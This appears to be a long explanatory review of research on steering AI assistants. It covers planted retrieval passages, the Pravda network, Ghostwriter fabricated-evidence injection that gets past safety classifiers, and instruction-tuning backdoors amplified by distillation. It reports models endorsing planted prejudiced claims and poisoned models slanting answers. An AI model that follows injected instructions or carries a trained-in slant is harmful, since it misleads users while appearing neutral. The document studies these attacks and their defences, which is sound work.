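The score takes little work because nobody has to label any passages. But the calculation doesn't establish which end of the scale means support, since $-\mathbf{u}$ fits the data exactly as well as $\mathbf{u}$. The score could also measure something other than stance. If half of the passages were about jobs and half about flooding, the largest difference between them might be their subject.

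Wu and Saxena checked the polarization score on 350 passages about 50 questions. GPT-5.2 rated each passage on a seven-point scale from opposition to support, and the researchers compared the order of its ratings with the order of the scores. The average rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 means the two orders are identical. No person rated these passages. The researchers cite an earlier comparison of such ratings with human ones, but it used a different model. The 0.91 therefore mainly shows that two automatic methods rank the passages similarly.

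The bias in an answer is then the difference between two scores for the same question, much like the shift in a target rate:

$$B_{\text{response}}=\text{PS}(\text{answer with planted passages})-\text{PS}(\text{answer without them})$$

### What the planted passages did

The main test used 452 contested questions and a database of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. For each question, the system retrieved five passages from the database. The simulated attacker could add 1, 5 or 10 passages per question, written by a language model, but couldn't read or change anything already in the database.

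About 87% of the planted passages both matched the question better than the genuine ones and consistently favored the chosen side. In the worst case, planted passages outnumbered relevant genuine ones by 98 to 1 across the sets of five retrieved passages. The answers shifted toward the chosen side, and shifted further as the number of planted passages grew. The shift was similar for Llama 3, a DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1, despite instructions to weigh the evidence critically.

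The shift was smaller on narrower questions, such as how the national backgrounds of two film directors shaped their work, because these leave less room for true passages to disagree. But the polarization score has no natural unit, so these results don't show how different the answers would look to a reader.

The researchers also tried fact-checking the passages with WikiCheck, a program that compares sentences with Wikipedia, but it didn't help. It couldn't confirm or refute roughly 70% of the sentences, planted or genuine. Of the rest, it confirmed 73% to 79% in the planted passages but only 63% in the genuine ones, so a filter based on it would tend to remove the genuine pages first. Because WikiCheck rejected more than a third of the sentences it could check in genuine pages, it isn't very reliable, and its approval is weak evidence that the planted passages were true.

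Reranking, a second sorting of the search results, did better. One common method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), avoids passages that resemble those already chosen. With MMR and two similar methods, planted passages still took about a fifth of the places or more when the attacker added five or ten. MMR also pushed out many useful pages. Relevant genuine pages filled 64% of the places before the attack, but only 22% to 34% during it with MMR.

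### An earlier attack and its 54 students

Wu and Saxena built on *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which assumes a more powerful attacker. This attacker can edit documents already in the database, as a Wikipedia contributor can, and tries to shift the answers to many related questions by editing a few documents. Gong, Chen and colleagues took arguments for and against controversial proposals from ProCon.org and had a language model write up to 40 questions on each topic. They then reworked low-ranking documents on one side to match many of these questions. In tests on three retrieval systems that the attacker had no access to, the favoured side's share of the top three results rose by 16 to 26 percentage points.

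A rater model scored each answer 0 for opposition, 1 for neutrality and 2 for support. The average change was about 0.5, the figure the researchers give in their introduction. But the answers also changed by about 0.24 without any edits, because the model's output varies from run to run. The manipulation therefore added about 0.25, a quarter of the distance between neutrality and support.

The researchers also tested the effect on people. Fifty-four college students questioned an assistant about two topics, and half of them unknowingly used a manipulated version. All the students then rated their opinions, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). On whether people should become vegetarian, the group with the manipulated assistant averaged 0.61 and the other group 0.45. On whether humans should colonise space, where the planted documents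 argued against it, the group with the manipulated assistant averaged 0.59 and the other group 0.76.

Both differences are large for only three rounds of questions per topic. But each group had only 27 people, and the paper doesn't mention measuring their opinions beforehand, so part of each difference may have existed before the experiment.

### How the shift grows with the share of planted documents

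In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the shift in plainer units and test newer models. They asked 210 questions on 42 contested topics and scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it opposed it. They then planted two to seven documents per topic, all on the same side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 planted documents and, after some review, judged that all 252 contained verifiable claims supported by their sources, which is much better evidence of truthfulness than WikiCheck's.

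The table gives the average score of the answers from the main model, Claude Opus 4.8.

| Mean share of planted documents | Documents planted in favour | Documents planted against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

A score of +0.373 means supportive answers outnumbered opposing ones by about 37 per 100 answers. The shift grew at every step in both directions.

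The percentages count only the ProCon documents on each topic, so 18.9% means that almost one argument in five was planted. The planted documents made up less than 0.6% of the whole database, which held more than 50,000 documents. Retrieval increased the planted share, and at the highest level an average of 1.4 to 1.7 of the five passages the model read were planted.

The researchers measured these scores from zero, but the average was +0.043 in a separate test without planted documents. Measured from that baseline, the largest shifts are about +0.33 and −0.37. The smallest shift in favour is doubtful because its margin of error includes the baseline.

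At the highest share, four other models from different companies also moved in the planted direction. They scored from +0.318 to +0.495 when the documents were in favour. When the documents were against, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick scored between −0.314 and −0.424, while Google's Gemma 4 scored only −0.095. The prompt required every model to answer directly, in three to five sentences, using only the retrieved documents. An assistant that also draws on its training, or has room to set out both sides, might move less.

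### Two ways to bring back the other side

Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, looks for the pattern that a successful attack leaves. Planted passages have to match the question closely, or the model won't read them, and they have to lean the same way. BiasDef takes the candidates from the search and notes how similar each one is to the question and what its polarization score is. It then tries different cut-offs $t$ for similarity and chooses the one where the scores below it differ most from the scores above it:

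$$t^{*}=\arg\max_t\sum_s P_{\text{below}}(s)\,\bigl[\log P_{\text{below}}(s)-\log P_{\text{above}}(s)\bigr]$$

Here $P_{\text{below}}$ and $P_{\text{above}}$ are the estimated distributions of the polarization score $s$ on either side of the cut-off $t$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. BiasDef discards every passage above the cut-off, which removes the passages that match the question best, and gives the model the five best matches from the rest.

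On the contested questions, this made the bias in the answers 5.1 times smaller for Llama 3, 6.3 times for DeepSeek and 8.6 times for GPT-4.1. On the two collections of narrower questions, it was 2.5 and 4.9 times smaller. Across these tests, 12% to 40% of the bias remained. BiasDef removed all the planted passages for more than 70% of the questions, but when the attacker added five or ten, planted passages still held about a fifth of the places on average, roughly as many as under the best reranking method. BiasDef's advantage is that it keeps more of the useful pages, which filled 48% to 60% of the places during an attack, about twice the share under MMR.

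Wu and Saxena argue that an attacker can't easily get around BiasDef, because extreme passages stand out and milder ones move the answer less. This constrains someone who wants to reverse an answer, but it matters less to a manipulator satisfied with a shift of a few percentage points, as in the laptop example.

Yang, Dong and colleagues try to balance the documents the model sees rather than identify planted ones. A small classifier labels the 20 best matches as for, against or neutral, and the system passes on the best two in favour, the best two against and one neutral document. If it can't fill a category, it searches down to the fiftieth result. The prompt also warns the model that its material may be unbalanced. At the highest planted share, these measures moved one score from +0.373 to +0.024 and the other from −0.325 to +0.019. The reductions were statistically significant at every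 planted share except the lowest. The classifier takes about a tenth of a second on a graphics processor, compared with nearly six seconds to write the answer.

Most of the improvement came from choosing the documents; the warning alone reduced the lean by at most 0.13. The choice has to consider stance, because five passages can use quite different arguments and still all be on the same side. When the planted documents argued against the proposals, MMR let fewer of them through, yet its answers leaned further against the proposals, at −0.148 compared with +0.038.

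### When the evidence is lopsided

Yang, Dong and colleagues limit their method to questions that have evidence on both sides and no accepted answer. Real users also ask questions that have one. One of Wu and Saxena's examples is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The unmanipulated answer says that extensive trials and monitoring over millions of doses have established its safety. The manipulated answer says the vaccine is generally safe, then adds that some experts are concerned about reports of persistent fatigue and possible long-term effects.

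For that question, the quota would make the system search through fifty results to find two passages that doubt the vaccine's safety, then give them to the model. The model might well write something close to the manipulated answer, even though nobody had attacked it. Journalists call this false balance, which means giving equal space to positions with very unequal support.

The quota could even help a manipulator. A planted passage against the vaccine has to outrank many good pages under ordinary retrieval, but with the quota it competes only with other passages on its own side. If those are rare, it is almost certain to be retrieved.

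BiasDef has no quota. Wu and Saxena also define bias as a departure from what retrieval would have returned without the attack, so a set of pages that was one-sided to begin with doesn't count as biased. This seems the right definition, but BiasDef can't apply it because it doesn't have the earlier results. It relies only on the pattern, which a real consensus can also produce. Medical reviews that address the vaccine's safety directly will mostly agree, while loosely related pages may contain varied opinions. BiasDef would then discard the reviews. If the loosely related pages agreed too, losing the reviews would do little harm.

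The formula always sets a cut-off, so BiasDef discards passages even when there has been no attack. Without an attack, the share of places held by relevant pages fell from 64% to 56%. Wu and Saxena describe this as a drawback of all such defences. Yang, Dong and colleagues report no comparable loss from their quota. When no documents had been planted, the quota raised an automatic rater's score for how well the answers covered the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. But covering more arguments is a clear improvement only if the question is really open, as all of theirs were.

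One reply, which Wu and Saxena point out, is that it is hard to write true passages against a well-established finding. The vaccine example weakens this reply, because it can be true that some experts have concerns even when the concerns are unfounded. Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and Saxena list vaccine safety among the "genuinely contested" questions. If two specialists can classify it that way, an operator who wants to switch on balancing only for contested questions will have trouble deciding which questions qualify.

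A defence could instead try to preserve the earlier mix of evidence. The operator would have to record which passages the system normally retrieves for a question and investigate any sudden influx on one side. The operator would still have to distinguish a campaign from a burst of new research, and this defence would not correct a database that was unfair from the start.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known attempt to fill search results with one side's material. It only partly resembles these experiments, because much of what it spreads is false and a fact-checker can refute it. It is still useful evidence of how mass publication affects commercial assistants.

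The Pravda network only republishes posts from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, according to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026). By November 2026, CheckFirst had collected more than 15 million of the network's articles, from 88 websites in 47 languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025.

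In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, announced that the network was trying to influence chatbots rather than human readers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). People now call this tactic LLM grooming. NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories, and they repeated the stories in 33% of cases (Shumlianskyi, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, 2025).

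Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure the following month. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each to allow for chance. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four supported the false claim with a Pravda link. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

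They also offer a different explanation, which is that the chatbots cited Pravda stories because reputable outlets hadn't covered the details they were asked about, a gap researchers call a data void. The citations came in response to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. If the network had influenced the chatbots more generally, the citations should have appeared under broader questions too.

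This is good evidence against general infiltration, although 13 questions is a small set. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, which Alyukov and colleagues rule out in their subtitle. Burke's deodorant also succeeded only where few people had written anything, and she had put it there on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues themselves note that someone can create a data void deliberately. Gaps in coverage explain *where* publishing many articles will influence AI answers, and a network that publishes millions of them will fill many gaps.

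Of the commercial AI products' answers that cited Pravda without endorsing the claim, about a third created a false balance by treating its propaganda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

More recent tests haven't settled the dispute. In late April 2026, NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude on ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude repeated them in 3 of 20 answers to prompts in the style of ordinary users, citing the Russian state broadcaster RT and three Pravda sites. Half of those prompts took the falsehood for granted and asked for more details. NewsGuard calls the result a sharp deterioration. But with only 20 prompts, the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%. When prompts that imitate a propagandist are included, Claude failed 5 times out of 30, compared with 3 out of 45 a year earlier,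 and chance could explain the difference.

The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the Pravda network in two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* ("Millions of news items as feed for chatbots"). By then the network had published more than 800,000 articles in German. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, but that figure covers false claims in the news generally, so it is weak evidence about Pravda.

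Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics, suggested to NewsGuard that the publicity may be worsening the problem. Articles exposing the network often link to its sites, and search engines tend to rank a site higher when more pages link to it.

Because researchers have identified many of the network's sites, developers can block them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing them from a language model's training data. Blocking is less reliable in a search assistant. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then began to cite the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. A manipulator who publishes true arguments on ordinary blogs and forums would be even harder to block, because most other pages on those sites are genuine and no single article contains anything to refute.

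## Fabricated evidence tested against safety classifiers

A manipulator with no true evidence for a claim can get a language model to invent some. In *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, Yang and colleagues tested this attack, which they called Ghostwriter, against assistants and safety classifiers. One model expands a claim, for example that Coca-Cola is the best drink for hydration, into a paragraph of made-up statistics in scholarly language. The attacker adds that paragraph to the text that another model receives with the user's question, along with instructions to argue for the claim whenever it is relevant.

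In one example, a board has to choose between Alex Harrison and Lisa Nguyen to run crisis operations, and the planted claim is that women are too timid to lead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first presented the claim as established, citing an invented survey of more than 5,000 executives. It then acknowledged Lisa's turnaround experience but suggested that Alex might suit the job better.

### Brands and more sensitive subjects

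The researchers collected 729 false or prejudiced claims. Each came with one question that raises the subject directly and another, like the board's, where the claim could sway a decision. The researchers generated the evidence with either GPT-4o-mini or a small Qwen model they had retrained for the purpose. GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer supported the claim, from 1 (contradicts it) to 10 (fully supports it). The table gives the average score of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 on the direct questions.

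| Subject of the claim | No manipulation | Evidence by GPT-4o-mini | Evidence by retrained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brands | 2.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Age | 2.3 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| Politics | 1.5 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Medicine | 2.6 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Psychological manipulation | 1.4 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Race | 2.2 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Sexual orientation | 1.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 |

The scores for the indirect questions were similar. For brands, they rose from 2.9 to 8.8 with GPT-4o-mini's evidence.

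Safety tuning offers some protection on sensitive subjects, partly because GPT-4o-mini sometimes refused to write the evidence. It offers almost none on brands, where the attacker doesn't need fake research. When the researchers replaced the invented evidence with a short supporting sentence, the average score for brands was still 8.2. For claims about gender, it fell from 7.8 with the full attack to 2.3.

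These scores measure how strongly an answer supports a claim, not a target rate. GPT-4o was also instructed to give higher scores to answers that cite data, so an answer that repeats the invented statistics scores higher than one that simply agrees. Twenty people rated 30 of the answers, and their ratings correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (0.955), but they too were told to score answers higher for evidence. An answer that scores 9 is much less subtle than the laptop recommendations in the opening example, so it should be easier for a safety classifier to catch.

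### Why safety tuning doesn't stop it

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but here the user's request is harmless. The invented paragraph looks like background material, which an assistant is supposed to use. Yang and colleagues argue that models have an "authority bias", a tendency to trust text that contains statistics, citations and cautious academic phrasing. The scores fell when they planted the claim without the evidence, which supports this explanation.

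But the scores also fell when the evidence was supplied without directions to argue for the claim, because the models then treated the evidence as something to quote. The high scores therefore depend partly on the models following an instruction. Under the full attack, the answers also rarely attributed the claim to an outside source, a clue that might help the reader. In a sample of 20 topics, only 5% did, compared with 70% when the planted text was a short supporting sentence.

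Other research is mixed on how models respond to signs of authority. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* put false medical information into realistic hospital discharge notes and social media conversations. The notes misled the models more often than the conversations did, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the same study, reports that most kinds of fallacious argument made the models less likely to accept a false claim, but appeals to authority made them more likely to.

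In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with real and invented citations attached. The journal's prestige made almost no difference. An invented citation made every model more likely to get a true claim wrong, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, error rates rose slightly for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, but fell by 7 to 14 points for Llama 3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. These three models apparently became more likely to reject any claim that came with a citation.

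This suggests that "authority bias" is too simple an explanation. It doesn't refute the Ghostwriter results, because a citation with an author, a journal and a year is far less persuasive than a paragraph of argument.

### Reasoning models and models behind a classifier

Yang and colleagues tested three reasoning models and three models that they describe as having a safety classifier in front. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which might help them notice that the evidence is suspect. Each model answered 33 questions, three from each category of claim. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the number of answers that scored 8 or more.

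| Model | Type | Evidence by GPT-4o-mini | Evidence by retrained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 9.70 (33) | 9.76 (32) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reasoning | 9.45 (32) | 9.64 (32) |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 9.21 (30) | 9.91 (33) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Classifier in front | 8.85 (29) | 9.27 (30) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Classifier in front | 7.00 (22) | 8.49 (28) |
| GPT-5.4 | Classifier in front | 7.15 (23) | 8.42 (27) |

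The extra reasoning didn't help. The classifiers helped, but at least two thirds of the answers still strongly supported the false claim. The researchers call GPT-5.4 the most robust, although Opus 4.7 did about as well. They don't report scores for these six models without manipulation, so it's unclear how much the manipulation changed their answers.

Individual cases showed that nearly all of the protection came from the classifier blocking the input, which counted as a score of 1. If the input got past the classifier, the model endorsed the claim.

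An operator running an ordinary quality test would see little sign of the planted text. On 384 exam questions about unrelated subjects, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 77.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 71.6% to 69.8% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 74.5% to 69.8% for GPT-4o.

### What Llama Guard missed

To compare Llama Guard with human judgement, the researchers had 20 people label 30 manipulated answers as safe or unsafe. People marked 23 of the answers (76.7%) unsafe, and Llama Guard marked 17 (56.7%). The reported Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0.426, which implies that they disagreed about eight answers, seven that only the people marked unsafe and one that only Llama Guard did. The study also reports 70% agreement, which doesn't quite fit these figures. If neither were stricter than the other, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time, so this is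 only moderate evidence that Llama Guard misses more than people do.

The human raters and Llama Guard also used different definitions of "unsafe". The researchers told the raters to count misinformation as unsafe, including unverifiable claims that could mislead users. Llama Guard has no general category for misinformation, and neither does OpenAI's Moderation API, judging by the categories in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). Part of the 20-point gap therefore comes from this difference in definitions and is weak evidence of how well Llama Guard understands text.

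The results for the full set of claims support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues report unsafe answers as a percentage of the bare claims that Llama Guard marked unsafe, and their percentages are consistent with 113 such claims. If so, Llama Guard passed more than 600 of the 729 claims before anyone had disguised them in scholarly language, so that language can't be why they passed.

Detection also depends on the classifier. In a sample of 100 manipulated answers, Llama Guard flagged 72% and GPT-5.4, used as a classifier, flagged 93%. GPT-5.4 also flagged 11% of the unmanipulated answers. It can recognise most manipulated answers as harmful when its only task is to judge them, even though it often produces such answers itself. Llama Guard's 72% is hard to reconcile with its results on the full set, where the same calculation suggests that it flagged only about 11% or 31% of GPT-4o's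 answers to direct questions, depending on which model wrote the evidence.

### Other tests of implicit harm

Classifiers have similar trouble with implied prejudice. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, tested Llama Guard 3 on existing collections of biased text. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of biased texts a detector finds with the share of texts it flags that are in fact biased, and has a maximum of 100. Llama Guard 3 scored between 80 and 90 on most of the collections of hateful text. It scored 17 and 36 on two collections of stereotypes, and less than 1 on sentences that link occupations to gender.

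The researchers had given Llama Guard ten similar examples with each text, so showing a classifier examples may not be enough if its developers trained it for something else. After the researchers trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model, on this kind of material, it scored 95 on the stereotype collection, compared with 17 for Llama Guard. DeBERTa had an advantage because its training examples came from the same collections as the test. DeBERTa also wrongly flagged 22.5% of unbiased texts.

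Safety classifiers also struggle with conversations that gradually become harmful. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), toxicity detectors did badly on them and Llama Guard 3 did only moderately better. *AICompanionBench* (2026) used 20 language models to judge conversations with AI companions. Many of the models' alarms about manipulation were false, and one model labelled 417 of 465 harmless conversations as harmful. A stricter classifier can therefore make things worse by raising so many false alarms that nobody checks them.

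### A safety policy written for the attack

The most successful defence in the Ghostwriter study was a new list of harms, which the researchers used with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that OpenAI released in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), these models label content under any written policy the operator provides. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subtle subjects and for developers who have too few examples to train their own classifier, as long as speed matters less than accuracy.

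Yang and colleagues wrote a policy against misinformation disguised as credible information. Its 14 rules cover tactics such as false attribution to experts, misleading statistics and correlation passed off as causation. The smaller of the two models then checked finished answers under this policy. The researchers also tried the policy, unchanged, on claims from two existing collections, BBQ and ToxiGen.

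| Source of the claims | Manipulated answers detected | Unmanipulated answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own set | 80.5% | 1.4% |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 76.8% | 2.1% |
| ToxiGen (statements about minorities) | 72.3% | 3.5% |

For comparison, Llama Guard 4 and a prompted GPT-4o each found at most 55% of the problematic answers, although more than 92% of the answers they flagged were problematic. The check takes about 0.45 seconds and costs about a tenth of a cent per answer.

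Manipulated answers may be rare, and if so, most alarms would be false even at a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Suppose one answer in a thousand is manipulated. Out of 100,000 answers, the classifier would correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag about 1,400, so about one alarm in 18 would be real. An operator could still use the alarms to decide which answers to investigate, but if the operator blocked every flagged answer, most of the blocked answers would be honest.

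The real false-alarm rate could also be higher. The unmanipulated answers in the test responded to questions about false claims and usually contradicted them. A well-researched answer that cites genuine studies looks much more like a manipulated one, and the classifier can't look up whether the studies exist. The researchers don't report testing the classifier on such answers, or against an attacker who has read the policy and adapts to it.

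Still, the results suggest that the list of harms matters a great deal. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model with policies modelled on the standard lists of two other classifiers. The model had to judge instructions to a robot that imply harm without ordering it, such as turning on a stove where a cat likes to sit. With those lists, it missed 69% and 74% of the dangerous instructions. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results show that a classifier able to read any policy still does poorly with an unsuitable one.

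Classifiers also struggle to apply longer policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could name every rule that the chatbot or user had broken in a conversation. With about 16 independent rules per policy, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model got the complete set right in 36.8% of cases. This fell to 2.3% when the rules had exceptions and conditions, and to zero when the policy also used unfamiliar concepts. GPT-5.5 scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% on the same three tests.

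This is much harder than the task in the Ghostwriter study, which was to decide whether an answer breaks any rule at all. Checking one rule at a time raised the smaller model's score from 2.3% to 28.4%, but requires many more runs. Even GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a forbidden claim as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. An assistant that quotes a vaccine myth to correct it could therefore trigger a false alarm.

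Training may help classifiers apply written policies better. In *AdaGuard* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct decisions, improved detection of misinformation more than detection of most other harms.

### Defences that users can try

Yang and colleagues also tested defences that don't need a separate classifier. Adding a warning to the user's question had no effect. A system prompt that told the model to watch for planted viewpoints and rely on its own knowledge helped a little but failed against well-disguised claims.

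A suspicious user can also ask the assistant to reveal any hidden text. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated parts of it, while GPT-4o refused every time. A refusal does not prove manipulation, because assistants often have instructions to keep ordinary system prompts confidential.

### When the answer contains nothing false

The tailored policy works because the manipulated answers contain recognisable signs of manipulation, such as an invented survey or a sweeping statement about women. Many of the claims in the study are openly offensive or dangerous, and a classifier can recognise some of them from the wording alone. Milder promotion contains fewer of these signs. For example, an answer that recommends brand A's laptop for its good keyboard breaks none of the 14 rules if the keyboard is good.

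One rule prohibits one-sided claims presented as balanced, so the policy might catch some answers based on true but one-sided passages, though the researchers didn't test this. The policy also exempts answers that acknowledge uncertainty or give several perspectives, and a slightly slanted answer can do both.

Bias can also affect a decision without appearing in the text. In *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, Jahara, Dredze and Levy (2025) first asked models directly whether a man or a woman was doing a stereotyped activity. Llama 3.1 70B refused to choose in 76% to 81% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 86% to 96%. They then gave models logic puzzles in which the clues determine, for example, who is the doctor and who is the nurse. The models solved these more accurately when the solution matched gender stereotypes. A wrong answer that makes Ben the doctor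 contains no claim about women in general, so a classifier has no prejudiced statement to flag.

None of the defences in the Ghostwriter study looked up the sources the answers cited. Checking them could have exposed the invented research in the answer about Alex and Lisa. But Claude could have left the research out and recommended Alex for his successful product launches, which were part of the board's question. That answer would have been accurate and polite, and an unmanipulated assistant might have given it too.

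## Training data that teaches a model to favour a brand or viewpoint

A fabricated survey or a planted memory note can influence an answer only if it is in the text the model reads at that moment, and anyone who can inspect that text may find it. A model that learned its bias in training can give biased answers even when the system prompt, the retrieved pages and the user's question are all free of manipulation. Asking the assistant for its hidden instructions won't reveal the bias, because it has no such instructions.

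Most experiments on this kind of data poisoning target instruction tuning, the stage when developers train a model on example requests paired with good answers. These example sets are tiny compared with the web text the model has already learned from, but they strongly affect how it behaves.

### A model that acts on an instruction nobody gave

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer questions about a chosen topic as if each came with an extra instruction. In one test, the instruction was to be subtly more negative about Joe Biden where appropriate. The poisoned examples paired ordinary questions about Biden with answers that followed this instruction, but the instruction appeared nowhere in the data. The researchers mixed these examples into the 52,000 used to train Alpaca, an early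 open chatbot with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

The share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40% with 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the training data. It reached 26% with half as many examples and only 44.5% with ten times as many. Some questions, such as which president Biden served under, can't be answered with a slant.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the share of negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. The researchers suspect that a model's views on a topic are harder to shift if its earlier training data already covered that topic extensively. If so, it would be easier to bias a model about a new brand than about a long-running controversy.

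The clean model gave negative answers about Biden only 11% of the time when the researchers explicitly told it to. Training was therefore much more effective than an instruction, at least for a model this small. It can also be harder to discover. Users found xAI's instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump because it was in the system prompt, and Yan and colleagues point out that a developer could avoid such a discovery by training the bias into its own model.

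The slant lowered the average rating GPT-4 gave to answers about Biden from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. The average for general questions barely changed, from 5.1 to 5.0, so an ordinary quality test would show almost no change. When the researchers read the biased answers, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

A simple filter on the training data worked fairly well as a defence. The researchers had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and discarded those with low ratings. This brought negative answers about Biden and OpenAI back to about the clean model's level, although it worked less well for abortion and for examples that praised Biden. The researchers say the filter works because a poisoned answer follows an instruction that is missing from the example, so it doesn't quite fit the question. Asking the finished model to avoid bias had almost no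 effect on sentiment. It did somewhat better on a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still well above the clean model's 0.5%.

### Twenty-five examples from a contractor

Chaudhari and colleagues assume the manipulator is one of the contractors who write a developer's training examples, or someone who pays a few of them. The manipulator adds poisoned examples once, has no further access, and doesn't know which model the developer will train or which smaller model somebody will later distil from it.

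The researchers trained a teacher, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, on 10,000 examples, including a few poisoned ones that promoted Gibble, the invented shop. In the targeted version, 25 examples (0.25%) promoted it only in summaries of product reviews. In the untargeted version, 50 examples (0.5%) promoted it across many kinds of task. The researchers then trained a two-billion-parameter student on the teacher's answers to 5,000 other requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that promoted Gibble, averaged over three runs.

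| Version and task | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: review summaries | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| Targeted: all other tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Untargeted: tasks used to train the student | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| Untargeted: tasks that neither model had trained on | 5.6 | 33.4 |

Without poisoning, every figure was zero. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on exam questions in five subjects.

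The 0.25% figure makes the attack look slightly easier than it was. The poisoned examples came from one of the student's tasks, and the teacher's regular training data covered 20 other tasks, none of which the student would learn. The 25 poisoned examples were therefore apparently the only review summaries in the teacher's training data. A contractor whose 25 examples were mixed with several hundred unpoisoned summaries might have had less influence. The contractor also needs some idea of what the student will do, because the researchers assume access to a sample of the requests used to train it.

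A target rate of 69% is much larger than the five-point shift in the laptop example, and anyone who read ten of these summaries would notice the shop's name. Other versions of the attack are harder to spot because they don't repeat a name. In one, the models set children's poems in the United States whatever the title. In another, they suggested a meat dish when summarising reviews of a recipe, even a vegan one. The student did this in 72.4% of its summaries and the teacher in 46.8%.

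### Why distillation can amplify a bias

The student's training data contains far more promotion than the teacher's did. In the untargeted version, only 50 of the teacher's 10,000 examples mentioned Gibble. But the teacher went on to promote the shop in about 69% of its answers on the student's tasks, so roughly 3,460 of the student's 5,000 examples would have contained the promotion:

$$\frac{50}{10{,}000}=0.5\%\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{0.692\times 5{,}000}{5{,}000}\approx 69\%$$

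These examples covered ten different tasks. When most training answers mention Gibble, whatever the request, a student can easily learn that a good answer mentions the shop. This would explain why the student promoted Gibble six times as often as the teacher on tasks that neither was trained on.

The student model showed the bias more often than its teacher even on the same task, where a perfect copy would have the same rate. For review summaries, the increase from the teacher's 69.4% to the student's 76.9% could be chance, because the margins of error (9.8 and 7.2 points) overlap. But the student's rate was also higher in all eight of the other single-task comparisons, which used different models or different biases. Chaudhari and colleagues measure this increase but hardly explain it. One possible reason is that models tend to choose their most likely wording, so a habit found in most of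 the training examples can appear in an even larger share of the answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the teacher suggested meat in fewer than half of its recipe summaries and the student still did so more often.

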